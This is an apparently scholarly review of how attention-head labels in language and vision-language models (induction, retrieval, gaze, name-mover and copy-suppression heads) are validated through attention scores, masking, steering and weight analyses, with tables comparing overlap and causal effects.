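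The tasks also differ. Wang's model had to reproduce a block of 128 random tokens, and Wang measured the loss over the whole repeated block. Huang's prompts had four common English words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and Huang measured only the model's prediction of the fourth. A model could solve this shorter task in other ways, for instance by favouring the one word it has not yet repeated.

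The difference in how they removed the heads may matter even more. Huang removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero, which may disrupt later layers. Wang removed five heads together by replacing their outputs with averages. If several induction heads can compensate for one another, removing any one of them has little effect, and a ranking based on single removals will miss them all. Saldaña Ulloa's weak results for the top head in GPT-2 models are consistent with this explanation. Removing Wang's five heads together on Huang's prompts, and Huang's five together on Wang's, would test it.

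Until someone runs that test, the disagreement between the two lists means we can't use high attention scores to identify the heads whose individual loss harms copying most, or large ablation effects to identify the heads that carry out the matching step.

### What the label licenses

A high prefix-matching score lets a researcher predict that, when a token repeats, the head will tend to attend to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, even if the two tokens never appeared together in training. To say that the head also copies that token, the researcher needs the copying test or another measurement of the head's output.

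The causal claim is reasonable for sets of high-scoring heads, but the size of the effect has to be measured in each model. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from reproducing confidential text from its prompt and disables the five highest-scoring heads. This would remove most of the copying in GPT-2 small, but GPT-2-medium would still give the correct next token a probability of about one half. The engineer would need to measure copying after the change and compare it with the effect of disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

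Labeling a head an induction head doesn't show that it is responsible for few-shot learning. To show that, a researcher would have to remove the head, or a set containing it, and test the model on few-shot tasks whose answers it can't copy from the prompt. The researcher would also have to leave the top function-vector heads in place, because many of them have induction scores high enough to be counted as induction heads.

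## Retrieval heads in text and images

An induction head continues a passage that the model has already begun to repeat. A retrieval head is supposed to do something harder and find the fact a question asks about in a long document, then carry it into the answer. Masking experiments support the label well, because models stop finding facts when researchers switch off the heads that have it. But different scoring methods produce different lists of heads, and both text and image models can fail when researchers mask either of two lists that share less than half their heads.

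### The needle test and the retrieval score

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needles such as a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity for a visitor to San Francisco. They checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

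Their retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that a head is credited with copying. For each token of the answer, the head gets credit for a copy if the input token it attends to most lies inside the needle and is the same as the token the model writes.

Take an invented needle of five tokens, "The vault opens at noon", and one head:

| Token the model writes | Token the head attends to most | Copy? |
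|---|---|---|
| The | the first token of the document | no |
| vault | "vault" in the needle | yes |
| opens | "opens" in the needle | yes |
| at | "at" in an unrelated paragraph | no |
| noon | "noon" in the needle | yes |

The head copies three of the five tokens, so it scores 0.6. It gets no credit for attending to "at", because that is the right word in the wrong place. A head that gave 49 per cent of its attention to the right token and 51 per cent to another would also get no credit.

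Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths (1,000 to 50,000 tokens) and ten positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. This threshold is low, since a head can pass by copying just over one needle token in ten on average. About 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 per cent scored exactly zero. In a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B adapted for long texts, only 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

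The score also does not reliably distinguish retrieval from induction. Suppose the model has just written "vault". An induction head finds the earlier "vault" and attends to the token after it, "opens". If the model then writes "opens", the program counts that as a copy. A perfect induction head could get credit for every token of this needle except the first, a score of 0.8, without responding to the question. Real induction heads would score lower, because a word like "at" occurs many times in a long document. Choosing where to start copying requires the most retrieval, but the score gives the first token no more weight than any later one.

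### What happens when researchers mask the heads

Wu and colleagues tested the causal claim on new needles. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores far less. With the highest-scoring heads masked, the models still wrote fluent sentences but invented content, such as a recommendation to go to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1 per cent.

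They also collected some discriminant evidence. Masking made little difference when a Mistral model answered test questions directly from what it had learned in training. It hurt performance considerably when the model reasoned step by step, which required referring back to the question and its own earlier text. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the label were accurate, though induction heads might produce it too.

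Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, reports a starker result from a test in which the needle was a passphrase of five random characters that the model had to reproduce exactly. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, masking 87 detected heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 detected heads lowered recall to 0.58, and masking 58 random heads again made no difference. Exact matching may exaggerate the contrast, because getting four of the five characters right scores the same as getting none.

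### Two detectors, two lists

Bayram selected these heads with a score that takes less computation than Wu and colleagues'. It counts how often a head's most-attended token lies in the needle, looking only at the position where the answer begins. As a check, Bayram then computed a stricter score by supplying the correct answer and measuring attention from each of its tokens back to the needle. The two scores' lists of top heads shared only 22 per cent of their heads in Qwen and 47 per cent in OLMo.

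Those percentages are Jaccard similarities, which divide the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. When two lists are the same length and have similarity J, the fraction of each list that also appears on the other is 2J / (1 + J). This gives 36 per cent for Qwen and 64 per cent for OLMo. With lists of 59 heads, the size in Bayram's main Qwen run, about 21 heads would appear on both, compared with four or five if the lists were drawn at random from the model's 784 heads. The detectors agree far more than chance, but most of the Qwen heads that one detector labels are not labelled by the other.

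Part of the disagreement may come from induction. Measuring attention at the start of the answer identifies heads that locate the passphrase, while measuring it from later characters also identifies heads that only continue it. Bayram did not test this explanation.

Both lists can pass a masking test because the test measures the combined effect of a set of heads. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, 40 of which help with retrieval, and recall collapses once 20 of those 40 are masked. One detector returns 20 of the helpers and 40 heads that don't help. Another returns the other 20 helpers and 40 different heads that don't help. Masking either list destroys recall, while masking 60 random heads as a control removes only 2.4 helpers on average and has no visible effect. Both lists pass, although they share no heads and two thirds of the labels on each are wrong.

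Some of Bayram's other results suggest that real models have this kind of slack. Bayram zeroed the slowest-changing parts of the position signal inside heads, rather than removing the heads themselves. A head needs those parts to tell distant places in a text apart. In Qwen2.5-14B, doing this to the top-scoring 30 per cent of the labelled heads lowered recall by only 0.045, so the model still found almost every passphrase. Doing it to half of them lowered recall by 0.585, and to all of them by 0.975.

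In Mistral-7B, the causal result depended on the detector used to choose the heads. When Bayram applied the same damage to half of the heads chosen by the quick method, recall fell by 0.205. Damaging control heads, which were supposedly unrelated heads in the same layers, lowered it by 0.415. With heads chosen by the stricter method, recall fell by 1.00, and damaging the control heads had no effect. The quick method had probably missed many of the working heads, leaving them in the control group. When damaging the control heads lowers recall more than damaging the labelled heads, the detector may be a bad one.

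The masking results therefore justify a claim about a set of heads, such as "OLMo-2 cannot recover the passphrase without these 87 heads", but not the label on any particular head. An experimenter could test the labels more directly by masking only the heads that one detector selects and the other rejects, and checking whether recall changes.

### Other questions, tokens and languages

A needle test differs from ordinary reading because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text and the model only has to repeat it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead used 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. They scored each head by the attention from the question's tokens to the passages containing the answer, whether or not the model copied any words.

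In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads on this score included only 8 of the top 32 on the copying score. The two top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Randomly chosen lists would share about one head in the top 32 and four in the top 64. Zhang and colleagues then masked each list of 32 and ran the needle test. The model failed almost completely with the query-focused heads masked, but declined much less with the copying heads masked.

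The heads found on needles mattered less on needles than the heads Zhang and colleagues found. Distribution shift alone would not explain this, so the copying score is probably partly at fault. Zhang and colleagues changed both the data and the place from which they read attention, however, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Still, it shows that a list of heads can pass Wu and colleagues' masking test and leave out heads that matter more for the same test.

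Every method so far gives a model one fixed list of retrieval heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. Llama-3.1-8B had an average of 13 active retrieval heads per token, and the set changed from one token to the next. Across the experiment, 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at least once. The active set had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores, which Lin and colleagues took as evidence that a fixed list misses much of the activity.

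The similarity of 0.35 understates how many of the active heads were on the fixed list. Even if all 13 had been in the top 20, the similarity would have been only 13 divided by 20, or 0.65. A rough calculation from the averages puts about 8.6 of the 13 on the list, or 66 per cent, and the same calculation gives between 63 and 73 per cent for the four other models Lin and colleagues studied. A fixed list of 20 therefore covers about two thirds of the heads active at a typical moment, but it leaves out many heads that retrieve only occasionally.

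Masking the heads active at each token hurt needle accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B much more than masking the same number, on average, from the fixed list. Lin and colleagues conclude that other heads can't replace the active ones. But the comparison favors the active heads, because the procedure first runs the model normally, notes which heads attend to the correct token, and then disables exactly those heads in a second run. The fixed list is chosen without that information. The experiment is still a caution for monitoring retrieval, because low activity in the top 20 heads would not prove that the model had ignored the document.

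The list of retrieval heads also changes with the language. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, translated the needles and used haystacks in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Depending on the model, between 42 and 58 per cent of the heads that qualified in at least one language qualified in all five. When the needle and the answer were in different languages, so that the model had to translate as well as retrieve, few of the highest-scoring heads were also among the highest-scoring ordinary retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the 15 highest-scoring heads for this task with English answers were also among the 15 highest-scoring ordinary retrieval heads for English.

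Patel and colleagues set their threshold at 0.01 and attributed it to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. At the lower threshold, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B (26 per cent) count as retrieval heads in at least one language. Because the count depends on the threshold, comparisons between papers need to take it into account.

Attention can also fall on the needle for reasons unrelated to the question, because some heads favour digits or the start of a paragraph. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) correct for this when detecting heads, using a method from earlier work. They measure the attention from the question to the evidence, then subtract the attention measured when an uninformative question is asked about the same document. Suppose one head puts 30 per cent of its attention on the evidence for the real question and 28 per cent for the uninformative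 one, while another puts 12 per cent and 1 per cent. The raw score ranks the first head higher, but the corrected scores are 2 and 11 percentage points, which rank the second head higher.

This removes one source of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, but a head whose attention follows the question may still produce output that the model doesn't use. Wang and colleagues therefore also masked the heads. They hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken or shown on screen, and compared masking the top 5 per cent of heads with masking equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, over three random draws. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, masking the labelled heads reduced recall of spoken numbers from 98.3 per cent to zero, while masking the random heads reduced it to 96.9 per cent.

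Between 69 and 83 per cent of the top heads were the same for spoken and displayed numbers. The overlap was lower when the target was a natural image instead of a number. Which heads rank highest thus seems to depend more on what is being retrieved than on whether it is spoken or displayed, so a head that retrieves numbers in every format may not be a general retrieval head.

### Twelve scores for heads that read images

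A vision-language model turns an image into tokens, which its attention heads process alongside the text. Two groups published labels for heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, and they validated their labels differently.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked what was happening in each panel. They scored each head by how strongly the last token of the prompt attended to the panel they asked about, and labelled the top 100 of 1,152 heads "gaze heads". To test these heads, they forced the heads' image attention onto one panel and had another language model judge which panel the answer described. The judged panel matched the chosen one 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Doing the same to random heads failed to redirect the answer.

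Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around an object described in words, and scored heads by their attention from the answer's tokens to the correct region. They called the top 20 "visual retrieval heads". Masking these heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still produced properly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places, which is good evidence that masking had not simply broken the models.

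Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how far such labels depend on choices inside the score. All their scores measure the average attention from certain text tokens to the correct region of an image, but they vary three things:

- The question can name a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or describe an object ("Find the truck.").
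- The attention can come from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
- The images can be comic panels or ordinary photographs.

Kadir and Sonntag computed 12 scores for every head in Qwen3-VL-8B, one for each combination of two kinds of question, three sources of attention and two sets of images. These combinations include the settings of both published labels. They then compared the top 100 heads on each score, and split the data for each score into random halves to see how much disagreement came from sampling alone. The overlap figures leave out the two scores that combine position questions with answer tokens.

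| What differs between two lists | Heads shared, out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the half of the data | – | 96–99 |
| Set of images | 84 (median) | 78–91 |
| Kind of question | 55 (median) | 35–79 |
| Source of attention | 49 (median) | 36–79 |
| Both lists random | 9 (expected) | – |

Two random lists of 100 heads, drawn from the model's 1,152, would share 8.7 heads on average (100 × 100 / 1,152). This baseline slightly favors the labels, because high-scoring heads cluster in certain layers. If both lists came entirely from the same 16 of the model's 36 layers, they would share about 20 heads by chance. For every pair of scores in the table, the lists share more heads than that.

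In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the scores are highly reliable but have only moderate convergent validity. A researcher who repeated any of these measurements on new images of the same kind would find nearly the same heads and might conclude that the label was secure. However, reading attention from a different token would replace about half of those heads.

### Masking and steering

Kadir and Sonntag then ran the same two causal tests on all 12 lists. They masked the heads to test whether the model needs them, which they call necessity. They also steered the heads, moving their attention to test whether the answer changes, which they call steerability. Neither property implies the other. For example, a model may have other ways to reach an answer, so it may not need heads that could still change that answer when steered.

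In the masking test, the model chose which of four lettered options a photograph showed. Kadir and Sonntag stopped the labelled heads from attending to any image token and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct letter. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the four options, and subtracted the second fall from the first. In the steering test, they put four photographs in a grid and asked the same question, with the content of each photograph as an option. They forced the heads' image attention onto one photograph, then onto another, and measured how much the probability of the first photograph's letter changed.

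They compared each list with layer-matched random sets that left out the labelled heads. The matching matters because a model handles images mainly in its middle and later layers. Random heads from the whole network would include many from layers where this kind of intervention could not have much effect, so the labelled heads would look special just because of their depth. The table gives results for four of the lists based on photographs, including how many random sets scored at least as high as the labelled heads.

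| Question and source of attention | Masking score | Random sets as high | Steering score | Random sets as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, question tokens | 0.126 | 0 of 250 | 0.148 | 8 of 20 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.036 | 0 of 20 | 0.169 | 4 of 20 |
| Object, last token | −0.002 | 15 of 20 | −0.132 | 16 of 20 |
| Position, last token | −0.002 | 17 of 20 | 0.159 | 7 of 20 |

All four lists based on question tokens, two from photographs and two from comics, beat all 20 random sets on the masking test. None of the four lists based on the last token did, including the two that use Gandikota and Bau's settings. Beating 20 random sets isn't conclusive when there are 12 lists, because a list of no special importance has a 1 in 21 chance of doing so. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for the two strongest lists, which combine object questions with question tokens,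 and both lists beat all 250.

The effect of masking is specific but not large. For the top row of the table, masking lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to about 0.88. Masking image attention in 400 random heads at once scored only 0.025, so general damage does not explain the effect. The 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002, so high image attention alone is not enough either. A second test hid only the part of the image containing the answer. Lists based on question or answer tokens removed 25 to 53 per cent of the effect of greying out that part entirely, compared with at most 1 per cent for lists based on the last token.

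On the steering test, no labelled list stood out from its random sets, probably because the steering is so strong. A head's attention to a token is proportional to the exponential of a raw score, and Kadir and Sonntag, following Gandikota and Bau's code, added 10,000 to the raw scores of the chosen photograph. This multiplies the weight of each of the photograph's tokens by e to the power of 10,000, leaving effectively no attention for any other token, including the text, whatever the head normally does. A hundred random heads steered this way no longer perform their usual function and instead write whatever they extract from one part of the image, which can push the answer in either direction.

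Masking has no such side effect. Blocking a head's attention to the image changes little if the head rarely attends to it, and other heads can still attend to the image. That is why the random sets stayed close to zero on the masking test, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for the two lists with 250 draws. On the steering test, individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84.

Random sets vary so much in their steering scores that comparing the labelled heads with only one set is nearly useless. The list based on comics, object questions and question tokens had a steering score of 0.173, and 2 of its 20 random sets scored at least as high. A researcher who drew only one of those sets would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding that the labelled heads scored higher, by a margin anywhere from slight to enormous. According to Kadir and Sonntag, both published validations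 used a single random set. This is a bigger problem for Gandikota and Bau's steering test than for Park and colleagues' masking test, assuming that random sets vary little in the masking test.

Weaker steering may work better, though its effect still depends on where a head normally attends. Suppose one head gives 5 per cent of its attention to a photograph, 15 per cent to the rest of the image and 80 per cent to text, while a second gives 1, 3 and 96 per cent. Adding 3 to the photograph's raw scores and subtracting 3 from those of the other photographs raises its share to 55 per cent in the first head but only 17 per cent in the second. In a small trial at strength 3, Kadir and Sonntag's two most necessary lists had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, higher than all the random sets. This result is promising but not firm, because each list was compared with only five random sets.

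Kadir and Sonntag's steering result means that the 83.1 per cent success rate for gaze heads should be compared with the rates for many random sets of heads. It does not overturn that rate, because they measured the probability of a letter, not the content of a free description. On a separate group of 11 pointing tasks, the top 20 heads under Gandikota and Bau's settings scored 0.139 on steering, and a layer-matched random set scored 0.102, or 73 per cent of that. In several other models, the random set scored near or below zero and the labelled heads scored well above it. Each model was tested with only one random set.

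### Could the two labels name different functions?

Low overlap between two lists is a problem only if both should contain the same thing, and Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think these should not in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. Activation patching between runs with different images and questions showed which heads carried which information.

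According to Gandikota and colleagues, when the model reads the word "star", "binding heads" match it to the correct panel. Other heads pass a pointer to that panel along to the position where the answer begins. Gaze heads follow the pointer and read the letter only at that position. When they copied the output of 16 binding heads from another run, in 85.9 per cent of cases the model answered with the letter in the panel that the other run had selected. With 16 random heads from the same layers, this happened at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

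On this account, a score based on question tokens should identify heads that select a region, and a score based on the last token should identify heads that read it. The depths of the heads fit that prediction. Gandikota and colleagues found the binding heads in layers 15 to 21 and the pointer in layers 23 to 29 at the position before the answer. The highest-scoring gaze heads of Gandikota and Bau are concentrated in layers 20 to 28, mostly above the binding heads but overlapping with them in layers 20 and 21. This difference in depth is only indirect evidence for the account.

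The same account could explain why masking the heads on the last-token lists had no effect. In Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice test, the options are in the prompt, so the model can compare them with the image before it reaches the last token. Masking the heads on their most necessary list only at the question and option tokens gave a score of 0.140, the same as masking them everywhere, while masking them only at the last token gave zero. Park and colleagues' models had to write out coordinates, and in that task a score based on answer tokens identified the most important heads. The heads a model needs seem to depend on when the task requires it to use the image.

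Two functions can't account for all the disagreement, however. Changing from position questions to object questions preserved 73 to 79 of the top 100 heads in lists based on question tokens, but only 35 to 37 in lists based on the last token. If gaze heads simply read whichever region the model has selected, the way the question identifies that region should make little difference. Either the last-token score picks up something besides reading, or "Find the truck" leads the model to do something other than reading at the last token, such as working out a location.

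An experiment on the panels with letters could distinguish between these possibilities. Masking the heads that select a region should make the model report a letter from the wrong panel, while masking the heads that read it should leave the model unable to name the letter in the correct panel. If masking either list of heads caused the same errors, the case for two labels would be weak.

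## Name movers and other roles inside a circuit

The labels "induction head" and "retrieval head" describe what a head does by itself, while other labels describe a head's role in a circuit, a computation that many heads share. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped the best-known example, a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The paper supported the circuit's most important labels with several kinds of test, but later work showed that at least one label was too narrow.

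The task is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that seven classes of attention heads together carry out roughly this procedure.

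| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Signal that the subject ("John") has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of that name |
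| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

### How a head earned the name

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. They held every other head at its normal value, so the change in the logit gap measured that head's direct effect. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, stood out for shifting the gap toward the correct name.

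This established that the three heads matter, but the label "name mover" also implies that they attend to a name and copy it. On average they gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The more attention a head gave to either name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues then used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Most later studies of induction heads omit a similar copying test.

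Replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped roles changed the logit gap from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the information about where the subject first appeared reduced the gap to −0.99, while reversing only the information about the subject's name reduced it to 1.77. The heads therefore work mainly by sending information about the subject's position.

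Under the proposed mechanism, the model discards whichever name occurs twice, so a second "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, it was 0.4 per cent. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the general rule more than the label on any one head.

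There is much less evidence on specificity. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online audit of the circuit, points out that nobody had systematically measured how removing it affects other tasks, such as factual recall. Wang and colleagues' own appendix also suggests that the label "name" is too narrow. When they gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and their backups also helped to predict the next token.

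### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads changed their behaviour and made up for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these heads, using a cut-off they called arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

That label depends on what a head does in a damaged model. When the model is intact, only four of the eight heads resemble name movers, so they are not all spare copies of one. Two of the others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to the subject, which is the wrong answer.

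Compensation by other heads also makes ablation results hard to interpret. The name movers would seem almost irrelevant if judged only by the 5 per cent loss. Path patching avoided this mistake by holding the other heads at their normal values, so they could not compensate.

Part of the compensation comes from heads that stop opposing the answer. Suppose that name movers add 3 to the logit gap and a negative name mover, reacting to them, subtracts 1. Removing the name movers also removes that reaction, so the gap falls by 2 rather than 3, although no head has taken over their function. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the removal, and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the total compensation.

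### A label that was too narrow

The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model avoid being too confident when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function, which they called copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war".

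McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the mechanism in the weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would put it among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7 per cent, predicting the token would draw more of the head's attention to it than to any other token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent a token as input and as a prediction, so the second result could have meant only that the head matches similar vectors. They therefore repeated the calculation with input representations on both sides, and found evidence that the head does more than match similar vectors.

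To see how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they built a reduced version of the head. It could respond only to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logits of those tokens. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal with this reduced head, and how far they moved with the head's direct contribution removed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

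effect explained = 1 − (divergence with reduced head / divergence with head removed)

The result was 76.9 per cent, so reducing the head caused 23.1 per cent as much disturbance as removing it. This remaining disturbance may come partly from the loss of other functions, or the reduced version may model copy suppression imprecisely.

The label "negative name mover" accurately described L10H7 on Wang and colleagues' sentences. But the word to be copied in those sentences was always a name, so tests on them could not show that the head also suppresses other words. An engineer who disabled L10H7 to make the model more confident about names would also change how the model handles repeated words in all kinds of text.

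McDougall and colleagues explain both negative name movers and Olsson and colleagues' "anti-induction heads" as instances of copy suppression. A head with a single function like this is easily mistaken for a polysemantic one because it affects several tasks. Only tests on varied text can show whether a head has several unrelated functions or one function that all those tasks use.

### Heads with more than one role

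The circuit's induction heads are better candidates for multiple roles. Two of them, L5H5 and L6H9, are also among the five heads whose removal destroyed most of GPT-2 small's copying in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. In the name task, they attend to the token after the subject's first appearance, as induction heads should. But the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as information about position. Changing the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads had at least 88 per cent of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent. The label "induction head" correctly predicts where these heads attend in this task, but not what their output contributes.

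A head's role can depend on the input. Wang and colleagues included L0H10 among the duplicate-token heads, although on ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token and attends to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name. It did not stand out on their test with repeated random tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) lists L0H5 in its place because that head had the highest duplicate-token score. Both choices are defensible, since Wang and colleagues were listing heads that matter in the name task, while the later list covers heads that attend to duplicates in general.

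Different tasks often seem to share heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues in which the GPT-2 Medium circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78 per cent of their heads. A label taken from either task would describe only part of what most heads in these circuits do.

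### Labels from the weights

Labels derived from a head's weights don't depend on a particular set of sentences. Elhelo and Geva (2024) derive such labels with a method called MAPS, described in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They compute a matrix M = E × W × U, where E turns each token into a vector, W is the head's OV matrix, and U turns the result into logits. Each entry in M estimates how strongly attending to one token raises the logit of another.

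MAPS scores a head on a relation, such as country to capital, using a list of pairs such as France and Paris. The score is the share of pairs in which the second token's entry is among the k highest in the first token's row of M, with k between 1 and 25 depending on the relation and model. A head that scores at least 15 per cent counts as implementing the relation. With 100 countries, a head could get the label while missing the right capital for 85 of them. The same head can also count as implementing several relations, and Elhelo and Geva found that this tended to happen more often in smaller models.

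They compared these scores with the outputs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B on short prompts. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names but about 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For matching a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt, which suggests that some heads change function with context. The high correlations are weaker convergent evidence than they appear, because computing either score involves multiplying by the same OV and output matrices and counting the same pairs.

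Removing heads is a more independent test. The table gives accuracy in one model for four relations and for control tasks that should not need the labelled heads.

| Relation | Intact | Labelled heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, labelled heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
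| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The results for copying names and for capitals provide the discriminant evidence that the original circuit lacked. For comparatives, removing the labelled heads also did considerable damage elsewhere, so that label is less specific. The results apply to sets of heads, which could contain more than a hundred, not to individual heads.

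Yamagiwa and colleagues instead used the model's weights to check the connections between heads. They measured the overlap between the directions one head writes to and the directions a later head reads from. Path patching had suggested links from an S-inhibition head, L8H10, to a name mover and two backup name movers, and these links had some of the 20 highest scores for signals that steer attention. Path patching had also found important links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the values that S-inhibition heads read. These did not make the equivalent top 20, so the weights supported this part of the proposed circuit less clearly.

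Researchers have also assigned these classes in other models. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that their measure works for labelled heads in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found consistent circuits for the name task across Pythia models of different sizes. But the classes do not always match closely across models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a large direct effect did not attend to the names.

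Agreement between labels means little if one labeller has already seen the other's answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 described the GPT-2 small circuit by citing published work. GPT-5 credited the original paper to Anthropic, although most of its authors worked at Redwood Research. It also described S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit, when their main effect is to redirect the name movers' attention. If an AI agent labels L9H9 a name mover, it may be repeating a published label instead of inferring it from an experiment.

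### Other ablations and other sentences

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the logit gap stayed at 87 per cent of its normal size, which is the best-known figure for the circuit. They left the feed-forward layers intact, so this does not show that the circuit's 26 heads can do the task alone. According to Mechanistic Validity, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the figure fell below 50 per cent under other ablation methods.

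A high figure does not show that the list of heads is complete either. If a model had two separate circuits, each sufficient for the task, either one would score 100 per cent despite leaving out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by class. But when a search program looked for the sets of heads that made the two differ most, their logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the normal gap, so heads outside the list can evidently perform some of the same functions.

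The choice of sentences also matters. Makou and colleagues report that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the circuit fails systematically on harmless inputs. They also report that Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and that these circuits fell into families that depended on the prompt's template. A name mover could keep its general role across templates while the signals inside it changed, so the label may apply to a new template even when a detailed account of the mechanism does not.

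Roles can also move between heads during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the heads that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia models. In Pythia-1b, L15H7 and L15H2 did almost all of this early in training, but by step 18,000 L13H7 had become the most important. Such changes often happened after the model's behaviour had stabilised, so an old label may no longer apply even if test results haven't changed.

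### Seventy-five circuits for one task

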